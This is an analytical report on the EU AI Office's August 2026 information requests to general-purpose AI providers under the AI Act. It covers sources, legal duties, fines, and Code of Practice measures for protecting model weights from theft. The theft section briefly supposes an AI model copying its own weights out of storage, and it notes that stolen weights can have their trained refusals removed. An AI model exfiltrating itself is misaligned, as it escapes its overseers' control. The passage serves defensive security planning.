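# What the EU AI Office's first AI Act information requests asked of general-purpose AI providers (August 2026)

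## What was sent, to whom, and how its content is known

In late August 2026 the European Commission used its powers over developers of large AI models for the first time under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Its AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some questions concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and the public summaries that developers must give of their training material. The letters have not been published, so their content is known only from what officials told reporters and from an article by a lawyer whose firm represents some of the companies under supervision.

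### The Office, the models and the two tiers of duties

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not an independent regulator. The Commission says the Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. To do so, the Commission can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures from their providers, and apply sanctions. The Office has a small staff. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported before the new powers took effect that 40 of its 140 people worked on AI safety.

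A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Large language models are the usual example. An early European Commission FAQ adds that a model working only in images or only in audio can qualify if it is flexible enough, and so can one that its developer has tuned for a particular field. The duties discussed here concern the model rather than the AI system, which is the chatbot or other product that runs on it. They fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

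Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some relief for open-source models. It requires technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a public summary of the content used for training. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class, to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also place a model there by decision. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's notice of 3 August, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives as examples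 cyberattacks, incidents involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and threats to fundamental rights.

The Act states these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025 with the Commission's support, turns them into concrete measures in three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. The first two chapters serve Article 53 and so concern every provider, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, is therefore not quite right to describe all three chapters as applying to the most advanced models. The August requests follow much the same division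 between all providers and those with the most advanced models.

The requests came when they did because the Commission could enforce providers' duties only from 2 August 2026, although those duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). In the year between, providers could decline the AI Office's requests for information. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an AI Office official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory training-data summary. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had meanwhile pointed out that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August.

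During the summer, lawmakers postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, but they did not change the date for the rules on general-purpose models.

### When the requests went out

The requests went out in the week of Monday 24 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August itself and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler is the founder of Prighter, a firm that represents providers of general-purpose models. He published his article, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, on 2 December with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

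Mätzler's date of 24 August fits press reports from the time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, draws on an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Commission had used its new enforcement powers for the first time that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the requests to MLex, a regulatory news service, on the same day. These two independent accounts put the sending no later than 26 August. Only Mätzler gives the 24th, and the letters may not all have been sent on the same day.

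Virkkunen confirmed the requests in a LinkedIn post on 29 August. An AFP report of 1 September, The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, places her post "over the weekend", and 29 August was the Saturday of that weekend. Many later accounts, including one by the news site Forkast, wrongly give 29 August as the date the Office sent the requests, but two news organisations had already reported them three days earlier.

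Another wrong date came about in the same way. On Tuesday 1 September the Commission told the Brussels press that it had sent the requests, and AFP reported the statement as that day's news. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) then gave 1 September as the day they were sent. If Mätzler is right, the letters had gone out eight days earlier, so the Office waited about three weeks after receiving its powers rather than a month. Anyone calculating the deadline for replies from 1 September would also be counting from the wrong day.

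### What the Office asked about

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described two strands in the requests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing an Agence Europe report, says one concerned safety and security, "notably the use of and the most advanced AI models" (the published wording is slightly garbled), and the other was "more on copyright and transparency issues". The spokesman whom Borak cites said the requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. These descriptions agree, but they are too broad to show what a provider would have had to answer.

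Virkkunen was much more specific in her interview with Euractiv, where she named four security matters. The Commission wanted to be sure that laboratories had good cybersecurity and physical protection to keep people or an AI from stealing their models. It also wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, and what happens to safety recommendations that laboratories receive from outside. Finally, it asked how laboratories monitor the use of a model after its public release.

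The same article reports that the Commission asked companies to explain in detail how they comply with EU copyright rules, and links this request to the training-content summary. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary form or had not responded to informal enquiries about copyright.

| Matter | Source of the report | Provision it appears to rest on |
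|---|---|---|
| Protecting the model and its infrastructure from theft | Virkkunen, in Euractiv | Article 55 |
| Access for external evaluators | Virkkunen, in Euractiv | Article 55 |
| Follow-up of outside safety recommendations | Virkkunen, in Euractiv | Article 55 |
| Monitoring of use after release | Virkkunen, in Euractiv | Article 55 |
| Training-content summary | Virkkunen, in Euractiv | Article 53(1)(d) |
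| Compliance with EU copyright law | Virkkunen, in Euractiv; Regnier, in The Star | Article 53(1)(c) |

The right-hand column is inference, because Virkkunen and Regnier mentioned subjects but cited no articles. However, Mätzler confirms that the extra questions for models with systemic risk concerned Article 55.

Nearly all the detail comes from one conversation, Virkkunen's August interview with Euractiv (see the middle column). A later remark partly supports it. At a summit in Dublin, she said that the Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the remark on 14 October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes it. The remark matches three of the four security matters she listed for Euractiv. Only the August interview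 supports the fourth, the follow-up of outside recommendations. Her list also omits the reporting of serious incidents, which might have been expected because it is also an Article 55 duty and had been in the news all summer. This omission is weak evidence that the Office did not ask about it, since an official summarising a questionnaire for a journalist may well skip a heading.

The officials' use of "transparency" is ambiguous. In Regnier's phrase it could mean the training-content summary, or the technical documentation that Article 53 also requires and that the Code's transparency chapter covers. Virkkunen's interview suggests it means the summary. Mätzler hints that the requests covered more. In his view, they show that the Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk, drafted the documentation, appointed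 a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. He presents these as the Office's expectations. They may reflect questions in the letters, but an experienced adviser could also have inferred them from the general drift of the correspondence. The requests probably covered documentation, but this has not been established.

Nothing Virkkunen or Regnier said suggests that the August requests dealt with the labelling of AI-generated content. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article on a Ukrainian news site that draws on the Italian agency ANSA, includes labelling in its account of the copyright and transparency strand. The labelling rules are in a separate article of the Act, Article 50, and cover AI systems rather than models as such. They began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day the Commission gained its powers over model providers, which is probably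 why the two were mixed up.

### Who received a request, and how many did

The Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had heard from the Commission, and none replied immediately. Virkkunen described the recipients only as some developers of the most advanced models and, in her LinkedIn post, as companies located across the world.

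She told Euractiv that the request for information did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them over the preceding months. Cornelißen, again relying on Agence Europe, writes that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal exchange with the Office. Together with her remark about unanswered copyright enquiries, these accounts suggest that the Office sent formal requests where it had not obtained what it needed informally.

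If so, receiving a request does not show that the Office suspected a company of a breach. AFP described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, and a company could receive one merely because it had never been in touch with the Office. Nor does the lack of a request in August show that the Office had found a developer compliant, since the developer may have handed over the same information months earlier or still have been discussing it.

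The rule is hard to apply from outside, as the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic show. Both had briefed the Commission on their summer security incidents before these became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext just before 2 August. That is close dialogue, and it might have kept both companies off the August list. But one of the same officials added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". By mid-September, Cornelißen notes, the Commission had not said whether either company had received a formal request. Reports naming them, such as the German dispatch *KI-Angriffe* (2026), came in October and concerned the incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

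The Commission gave the total number of recipients as "more than 30", according to AFP's report of its 1 September statement, Borak's report of the spokesman on 26 August, and the trade publication behind GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Euractiv, however, applies the figure only to the copyright requests, reporting that the security questions go to certain leading developers and that "in addition" more than 30 companies receive questions about copyright. Nemko Digital calls the copyright requests "a separate set", but it is retelling Euractiv's article and adds no evidence of its own.

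Mätzler instead says that the Office sent requests to a single group, providers of general-purpose models, and that those whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions under Article 55.

His version can reconcile the figures. If every recipient had to answer on copyright and training content, and a smaller number also had to answer on security, then "more than 30" is both the total and the number of companies asked about copyright, and none of the reports is wrong. This also matches the structure of the Act, in which Article 55 adds obligations to those in Article 53. Virkkunen said that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the summary or had left informal enquiries unanswered. If every recipient got those questions, every advanced developer asked about security must also belong to that group. That is plausible, given the complaint in March that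 the larger providers were hesitating over the summary, but no official has said so.

The other possibility is that the Office drew up two lists that overlapped partly or not at all. The total would then be higher than the copyright figure, and the Commission's "more than 30" would be true only as a minimum. Mätzler's account is somewhat more likely, because he writes from the recipients' side and because it doesn't require the Commission to have counted loosely. But when he says that all providers of models with systemic risk received the extra questions, he must mean all those among the recipients, because Virkkunen said that some were left out.

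None of this gives the number that would matter most for the safety questions, which is how many companies had to answer them.

### How much each source could know

Virkkunen and Regnier speak for the institution that wrote the letters, so there is no better authority on the subjects of the requests. They also had good reason to make the enforcement sound firm, since it was the first under a law that critics had called toothless and came at a time of public alarm about AI agents. Their descriptions are brief and spoken, and the fullest, Virkkunen's interview, is cited here from Euractiv's French edition. Her meaning is clear enough, but it would be unwise to rest a legal argument on her exact wording.

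Mätzler could know details that the officials left out, such as the title of the requests and the date they were sent, but his view is narrower than theirs in another respect. The Act requires providers established outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, and a firm that offers this service, as Prighter does, sees what its own clients receive. It may not know what the Office sent to a French or German developer, or to a large American company with its own lawyers in Brussels. Prighter also benefits commercially from an article telling providers that the requests were less simple than their title suggested and that the Office expects them to have a representative. This is a reason for some caution about the article's tone, but much less about the date or title, which other recipients could easily contradict.

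The reporters at Euractiv, MLex and AFP knew only what officials chose to tell them. Their reports are reliable for quotations and the dates of statements. They differ on how many letters there were and how the two groups of questions fitted together, because the reporters had to interpret brief remarks on those points.

Sites that rework other people's reports rank below them, and their quality varies widely. Cornelißen says which agency each quotation came from and says only that the requests were sent at the "end of August". Bot Mutiny attributes its claims to Euronews throughout. Forkast gets the date wrong and counts the days since the "activation of Article 50", the labelling rule, as though that article gave the Office its powers over model providers. Some thirty articles giving the date as 29 August would still be repeating a single mistake. Where only one such site reports a detail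 of the requests, this report gives that detail no weight.

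## What a formal request for information obliges a provider to do

Article 91 of the AI Act sets out most of what a provider has to do when it receives a request for information. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, has five short paragraphs. It is harder to determine how the article fits with the rules on fines, and what is meant by "simple", a word that Mätzler reports is in the title of the August requests.

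### What the Commission may ask for

The Commission may request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The additional information can take more work to supply. A provider can forward an existing document in a day, but it may have to write from scratch an account of how it follows up outside safety recommendations, one of the matters Virkkunen named.

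The Commission can send a request under Article 91 without suspecting anything, so a request to a model provider is neither a finding of breach nor an accusation of one. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance before it can open an investigation into an AI system. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own tasks. No official has linked the August letters to the panel.

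The main document a provider should have ready is the technical documentation that Article 53(1)(a) requires. The provider must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, but need not publish it. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. For every model they include:

- the tasks the model is meant for, its release date, its licence and how the provider distributes it
- its architecture, its number of parameters, and the kinds of input and output it handles
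- the training process and the main design choices
- the origin of the training data, and how the provider selected and cleaned them
- the computing power used in training, and the known or estimated energy consumption

A provider of a model with systemic risk must add its evaluation methods and results. Where applicable, it must also describe its adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and any later adjustments to the model, such as fine-tuning.

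Some providers can properly answer that they have no such file. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights does not have to draw one up unless the model carries systemic risk. It would still have to answer questions about its copyright policy and training-content summary, because the open-source exemption does not cover those.

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to a 3 August alert from the law firm WSGR. The firm advises them to document why they think a model qualifies for the delay. A company asked about such a model would do better to send that reasoning than to leave the question blank, especially if it has since updated the model and the Commission might treat the updated version as a new model.

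### The letter and the reply

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request, but the provider cannot object if it doesn't. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline for replying, and must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The provider or its representative must supply the information. A company must reply through the people authorised by law or by its statutes to represent it. Lawyers may submit the reply, but their client remains fully responsible for its contents. For example, if outside counsel relied on an old security policy and wrote that 40 employees can access a model's weights when the true number is 400, the Commission would hold the provider responsible, even if the provider had a claim against its lawyers. Article 101 allows fines only for intentional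 or negligent conduct, so a fine would depend largely on whether anyone at the company had checked the figure. WSGR advises providers to decide in advance who is responsible for the reply and who checks its accuracy.

Under Article 54, a provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before placing a model on the EU market. Open-source models without systemic risk are again exempt. The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and give the AI Office information on a reasoned request. The Office may write to the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the Office why. Article 101 provides for fines on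 providers only.

Article 91 sets no minimum period for a reply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, contains some rules on counting and extending the period. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), two weeks before the reported date of the letters. The regulation deals mainly with evaluations and fines, but its rules on time limits apply to any limit the Commission sets under the AI Act. Periods start on the next working day, so a provider that received its letter on Monday 24 August would count from the Tuesday. A provider can request more time if it gives reasons and asks before the period ends. It must send documents digitally, with a qualified electronic signature, and the Commission treats them as received on the day it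 acknowledges them, so uploading a reply late on the last evening is risky.

### What "simple request" could mean

The term "request for information" comes from EU competition law. Under Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs cartel and abuse-of-dominance cases, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by decision. A company has no duty to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it up to 1% of turnover if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. A decision obliges the company to answer, and the Commission can then also fine it for an incomplete or late reply and impose daily penalties. The company can challenge the decision in court.

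EU merger law has the same two forms of request, and a misleading answer to even a simple request can lead to a large fine. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information during its review of the WhatsApp takeover, and half of that was for an answer to a simple request.

Article 91 has only one form of request. The AI Act now also contains the two forms used in competition law, but in Article 75a, which lawmakers added in July 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75a*). That article covers certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, including those whose developer also made the underlying model. When the Office sends a simple request about one of these systems, it must tell the recipient that a reply is not required. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* traces the new procedures to the member states' Council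 drafting, which also limited the Office's powers in other ways.

Article 101(1)(b) allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request, with no exception for a "simple" one. The word "request" doesn't make compliance optional in this part of the Act either, since Article 93 uses the same word for the recall of a model, and a provider that refuses a recall also risks a fine. The August recipients may still have been free not to answer, and the Office may even have told them so in the letters if it reused wording from competition cases or from Article 75a.

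More probably, "simple" means the August requests were ordinary letters rather than formal Commission decisions. The implementing regulation fits this reading, since it provides for a decision when the Commission wants access to a model for an evaluation but has no equivalent rule for information requests. The letters are unlikely to have been Article 75a requests about chatbots or other systems, because Mätzler describes them as going to model providers, with extra questions on Article 55.

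Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to supply the information. If a company does not reply, according to Euractiv, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it does not answer that one.

The Act does not require this second step. Article 101(1)(b) applies as soon as a provider has intentionally or negligently failed to comply with "a request". One reason the Commission might still send another letter first is that Article 91(4) requires the first letter to warn of fines for bad answers but does not mention fines for failing to answer. A provider fined for ignoring the first letter could argue that nobody had warned it, and the argument would be much stronger if the letter had been called a simple request.

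The sequence Euractiv reported also resembles competition practice, where the Commission can follow an unanswered simple request with a binding decision. It is best read as describing how the Commission intends to proceed, and the reported title makes that reading more believable. A provider has no right to a second letter, so one that waits for it is relying on the Commission choosing to send it.

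### How large the fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a misleading answer. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover.

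These are maximum fines, and a provider would probably be fined far less for a first offence over paperwork. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before deciding. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under Article 101, bad answers and refused access carry the same 3% ceiling as breaches of the main duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failing to answer or denying access for an evaluation. That is the ceiling in Article 99(5) for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk products (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's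 *Chapter XII*).

Since July, under *Article 75c* as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the lower fine also applies to bad answers given to the AI Office, but only when the Office is asking about AI systems. A company with a turnover of €20 billion that makes both a model and a chatbot would risk up to €200 million for misleading the Office about the chatbot and up to €600 million for misleading it about the model.

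### Dialogue, evaluation, measures and proceedings

A request for information is one of several ways the Commission deals with providers, and press reports do not always distinguish between them.

| Step | Basis | What it involves | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | AI Office practice | Voluntary explanations and documents | No fine for refusing, but a formal request may follow |
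| Request for information | Article 91 | Documents and written answers | Fine under Article 101(1)(b) |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Access to the model itself | Fine under Article 101(1)(d) |
| Request for measures | Article 93 | Compliance steps, risk mitigation, restriction or recall | Fine under Article 101(1)(c) |
| Proceedings | Article 101 and Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Preliminary findings and possibly a fine | The Commission can decide without the provider's comments |

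The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues. In an official FAQ answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls them the "first tool of choice" and promises to continue and perhaps intensify them after 2 August. The Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient, which agrees with Virkkunen's account of why some providers received no request. The structured dialogue in Article 91 is more formal, and an invitation to one restarts the period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

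A reply to an information request is the provider's own account of itself. If that account is not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the board of member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, without first finding a reply insufficient. Under the implementing regulation, access may include source code, model weights and the hosting infrastructure, and the Commission can have the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, which is separate from the access that laboratories give to evaluators they choose themselves.

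Cornelißen reports that on 11 September, Commission spokesman Regnier was asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", which are the most drastic measures under Article 93.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets different conditions for the measures that could follow an unsatisfactory answer. The Commission can ask a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. The paragraph granting that power omits Article 55, which covers security and systemic risk. For those, the Commission can request mitigation only where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

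If a provider's reply reveals that it protects its model weights badly, Article 93, read literally, does not let the Commission demand better security based on that reply alone. The Commission would have to evaluate the model first, restrict the model's availability, or seek a fine for breach of Article 55. It could also persuade the provider to improve its security voluntarily. If the provider offers commitments on systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

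The Commission opens formal proceedings with a view to a possible fine. The implementing regulation confirms that it can use its other powers, including requests for information, beforehand. If the Commission opens proceedings and reaches preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Neither the 21-day minimum nor the page limit applies to a request for information. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a serious risk and, on the face of the evidence, an infringement.

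The August requests may extend the time the Commission has to impose a fine. It normally has five years from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. A request about that conduct restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a provider's breach ended on 1 March 2026 and the Office asked about it on 24 August, the Commission would have until August 2031 instead of March 2031.

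### Answering as a signatory

Signatories and non-signatories of the Code of Practice have the same duty to reply, but they have to prove different things. A signatory can organise its answer around the Code's measures and supply the documents the Code already requires, such as the model documentation form in the transparency chapter. Signatories of the safety and security chapter also have a written safety framework and a report on each model, which the Code requires them to give the AI Office. With a signatory, the Office can concentrate on whether the company did what it promised.

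A provider that has not signed the Code first has to justify its own methods, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers suggest using a gap analysis to compare those methods with the Code. According to Christoph, the Commission also tells signatories to expect more trust, and non-signatories to expect more requests and to provide more detailed information. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed.

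A company can sign some chapters of the Code and not others. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter when the Code opened for signature in 2025, so it would answer the security questions as a signatory and the questions on copyright and training content as a non-signatory.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance. A signatory that promised to monitor its models after release and didn't is in a worse position in one respect, because its own commitment shows what it should have done. When setting a fine, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account, which would normally help a company that kept them. There is also no sign that companies received letters in August because they had or had not signed, and the reasons Virkkunen gave for contacting companies could apply to signatories too.

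### Trade secrets

Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets, so a provider that withholds its training methods to keep them from competitors has given an incomplete answer. Article 78 instead requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect confidential business information, including source code. They may ask only for data that are strictly necessary, must keep them secure, and must delete them when they no longer need them. The Commission may share confidential information with authorities outside the EU only under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

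The protection becomes more complicated once a case opens, because a company that receives preliminary findings has a right to see the Commission's file, which may contain information from its competitors. Suppose the Commission brought a case against one laboratory and put another's reply in the file. The accused laboratory would receive the documents mentioned in the findings with business secrets removed. A small number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally read the full versions, under a duty not to show them to their client. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold or redact documents even from these advisers.

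Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can require a company that supplied a document to identify the secrets in it and justify each claim of confidentiality. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. A careful provider will mark its secrets in its first reply, even though no proceedings are open.

### Deadlines and later steps

Neither the Commission nor press reports have given the deadline for the August requests. The Commission also has not announced a second request to a provider that failed to reply, or a fine for failing to reply, so there is no public example yet of the sequence Euractiv described.

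The later steps on record concern the summer's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report from October, says the Office moved from voluntary to formal requests after judging the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for further information, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

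In the same newsletter, Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories urged the leaders to follow the information requests with the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check providers' claims independently, since the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that formal probes of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as that month.

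## Protecting the model and its infrastructure from theft

The first security matter Virkkunen named to Euractiv was theft, whether by people or by an AI. The AI Act and the Code of Practice make it fairly clear which questions a provider should be able to answer.

### What a thief would take

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, describes them as the parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites an estimate that training a model at the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros.

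Anyone with a copy of the model and suitable hardware can run it without the provider's filters, account checks and usage logs, which stay on the provider's servers. The copy keeps the refusals that the provider trained into the weights, but the thief can remove them with further training, usually with a tiny fraction of the original computing power. The provider can't close the thief's account or fix a dangerous fault it later finds in the model, and a recall under Article 93 wouldn't stop the stolen copy from running.

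### What Article 55(1)(d) requires

Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not define "adequate", specify which attackers the protection must withstand, or list any measures.

The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists the risks that protection should take into account: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. Providers can secure weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with digital and physical access controls, and the protection should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". Recitals are part of the Act's preamble and guide how its articles are read, but they create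 no duties of their own.

On this reading, a provider should guard against accidental leaks and unauthorised releases as well as hackers. An engineer might copy weights to a public server by mistake, for example, or post them on a forum in protest. A provider that sells only a finished chatbot has the same duty, because the European Commission's *Recital 114* page applies the requirement to models embedded in a system or product.

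It is less clear how far the duty protects a laboratory's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that weights can be isolated as a single digital artefact, while training methods are spread across source code, documents, messages and employees' minds, and a short conversation can give some of them away. The report identifies 44 ways to steal these methods and proposes a separate five-level security scale. Virkkunen spoke of stealing the model, so an answer about weights would meet her question as she put it. A cautious provider would also cover its training code and data, since the recital mentions algorithms and data sets.

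### The security goal in the Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the duty into Commitment 6 of its safety and security chapter. Signatories protect a model throughout its life, until they publish its weights or securely delete them. They first write down a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers they intend to withstand. The goal must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the signatories expect, given their models' current and expected capabilities.

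The Code describes the outsiders' operation as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

Insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have got themselves hired. They also include AI models with access to sensitive resources, so a model that copied its own weights out of storage would count as an insider. The Code therefore already covers the scenario Virkkunen mentioned, in which an AI steals the model. A criminal group that used AI agents to break in from outside would count as outsiders, with the agents as its tools.

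Commitment 6 does not mention foreign intelligence services. A provider has to include them in its list of attackers to defend against if it expects them to attack, and the developer of a leading model could hardly claim that it doesn't. But a provider that expects fewer attackers has fewer to defend against, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask how each company chose its list.

### What a complete answer would contain

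Appendix 4 of the Code sets objectives for five areas of security and lists measures for reaching them. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can introduce measures in stages as its models become more capable. The last column of the table is an inference about what a provider could usefully send.

| Area | What the Code lists | What a provider could send |
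|---|---|---|
| Security goal (Measure 6.1) | Non-state outsiders, insiders, other expected attackers | The goal, with reasons for including or leaving out states |
| General security (Appendix 4.1) | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules on portable devices, software updates | The policies, and the share of staff and devices they cover |
| Stored weights (4.2) | A register of all copies, encryption, alerts on copying, restricted entry to data centres | The number of copies and sites, who holds the encryption keys, inspection records |
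| Interfaces to the weights (4.3) | Access for authorised people and software only, checks at least every six months, code reviews, limits on output | The number of people with access, and the result of the latest check |
| Insiders (4.4) | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes for models, checks for tampered training data | Which staff the provider vets, and how it tested the sandboxes |
| Assurance (4.5) | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, bug bounties, intrusion detection, a response team | Reports, the faults they revealed, and the dates of repair |
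| Departures from the list (Measure 6.2) | Another measure with the same objective | A justification for each one |

Much of Appendix 4 applies to "unreleased" parameters. Under Commitment 6, weights are released when anyone can download them. A chatbot may have a hundred million users while its weights remain unreleased, because those users only send it text and receive text back.

The Code calls for encrypting model weights in storage and in transit, and decrypting them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The weights are more vulnerable while the model is running, because the chips have to work with unencrypted numbers. For this stage, the Code suggests confidential computing (hardware that shields data in use even from the machine's operator) "as appropriate".

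Limits on outgoing traffic work because model weights are large files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 27 minutes. If the provider capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, copying would take about 185 days, giving a security team a good chance of noticing. A cap that tight would be impractical on a busy public service, whose ordinary answers require far more traffic, but a provider could impose something close to it on the machines where it stores the weights.

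A good answer would contain figures and dates that the Office could check, unlike a general claim such as "We apply industry-leading encryption". For example, a provider could state that 14 copies of the model exist at five sites, that 60 people can access them, and that the last review removed nine people's access. The Office could then ask why 69 people had access before the review.

Signatories should have most of this ready. The report they give the AI Office on each model, normally by the time they place it on the market, has to describe their security goal, their mitigations and any departures from the list. It also has to include any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A signatory asked about theft in August could therefore refer to its model report and attach any changes. A provider that has not signed could still use the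 same structure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code's chapter, provides a template.

The weakest part of the list is assurance. The Code calls for outside reviews if the provider's "internal expertise is inadequate", but the provider initially makes that judgement. A company that trusts its own security team might therefore send the Office only that team's assessment of its own work.

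### Theft, misuse and escape

Preventing theft of a model is a different task from preventing customers from misusing it. If a customer uses a model to help plan a cyberattack, the weights never leave the provider's servers, so even perfect encryption would not prevent the misuse. Filters, trained refusals and limits on access might, and the Code places these under Commitment 5, on safety. The legal basis is mainly Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

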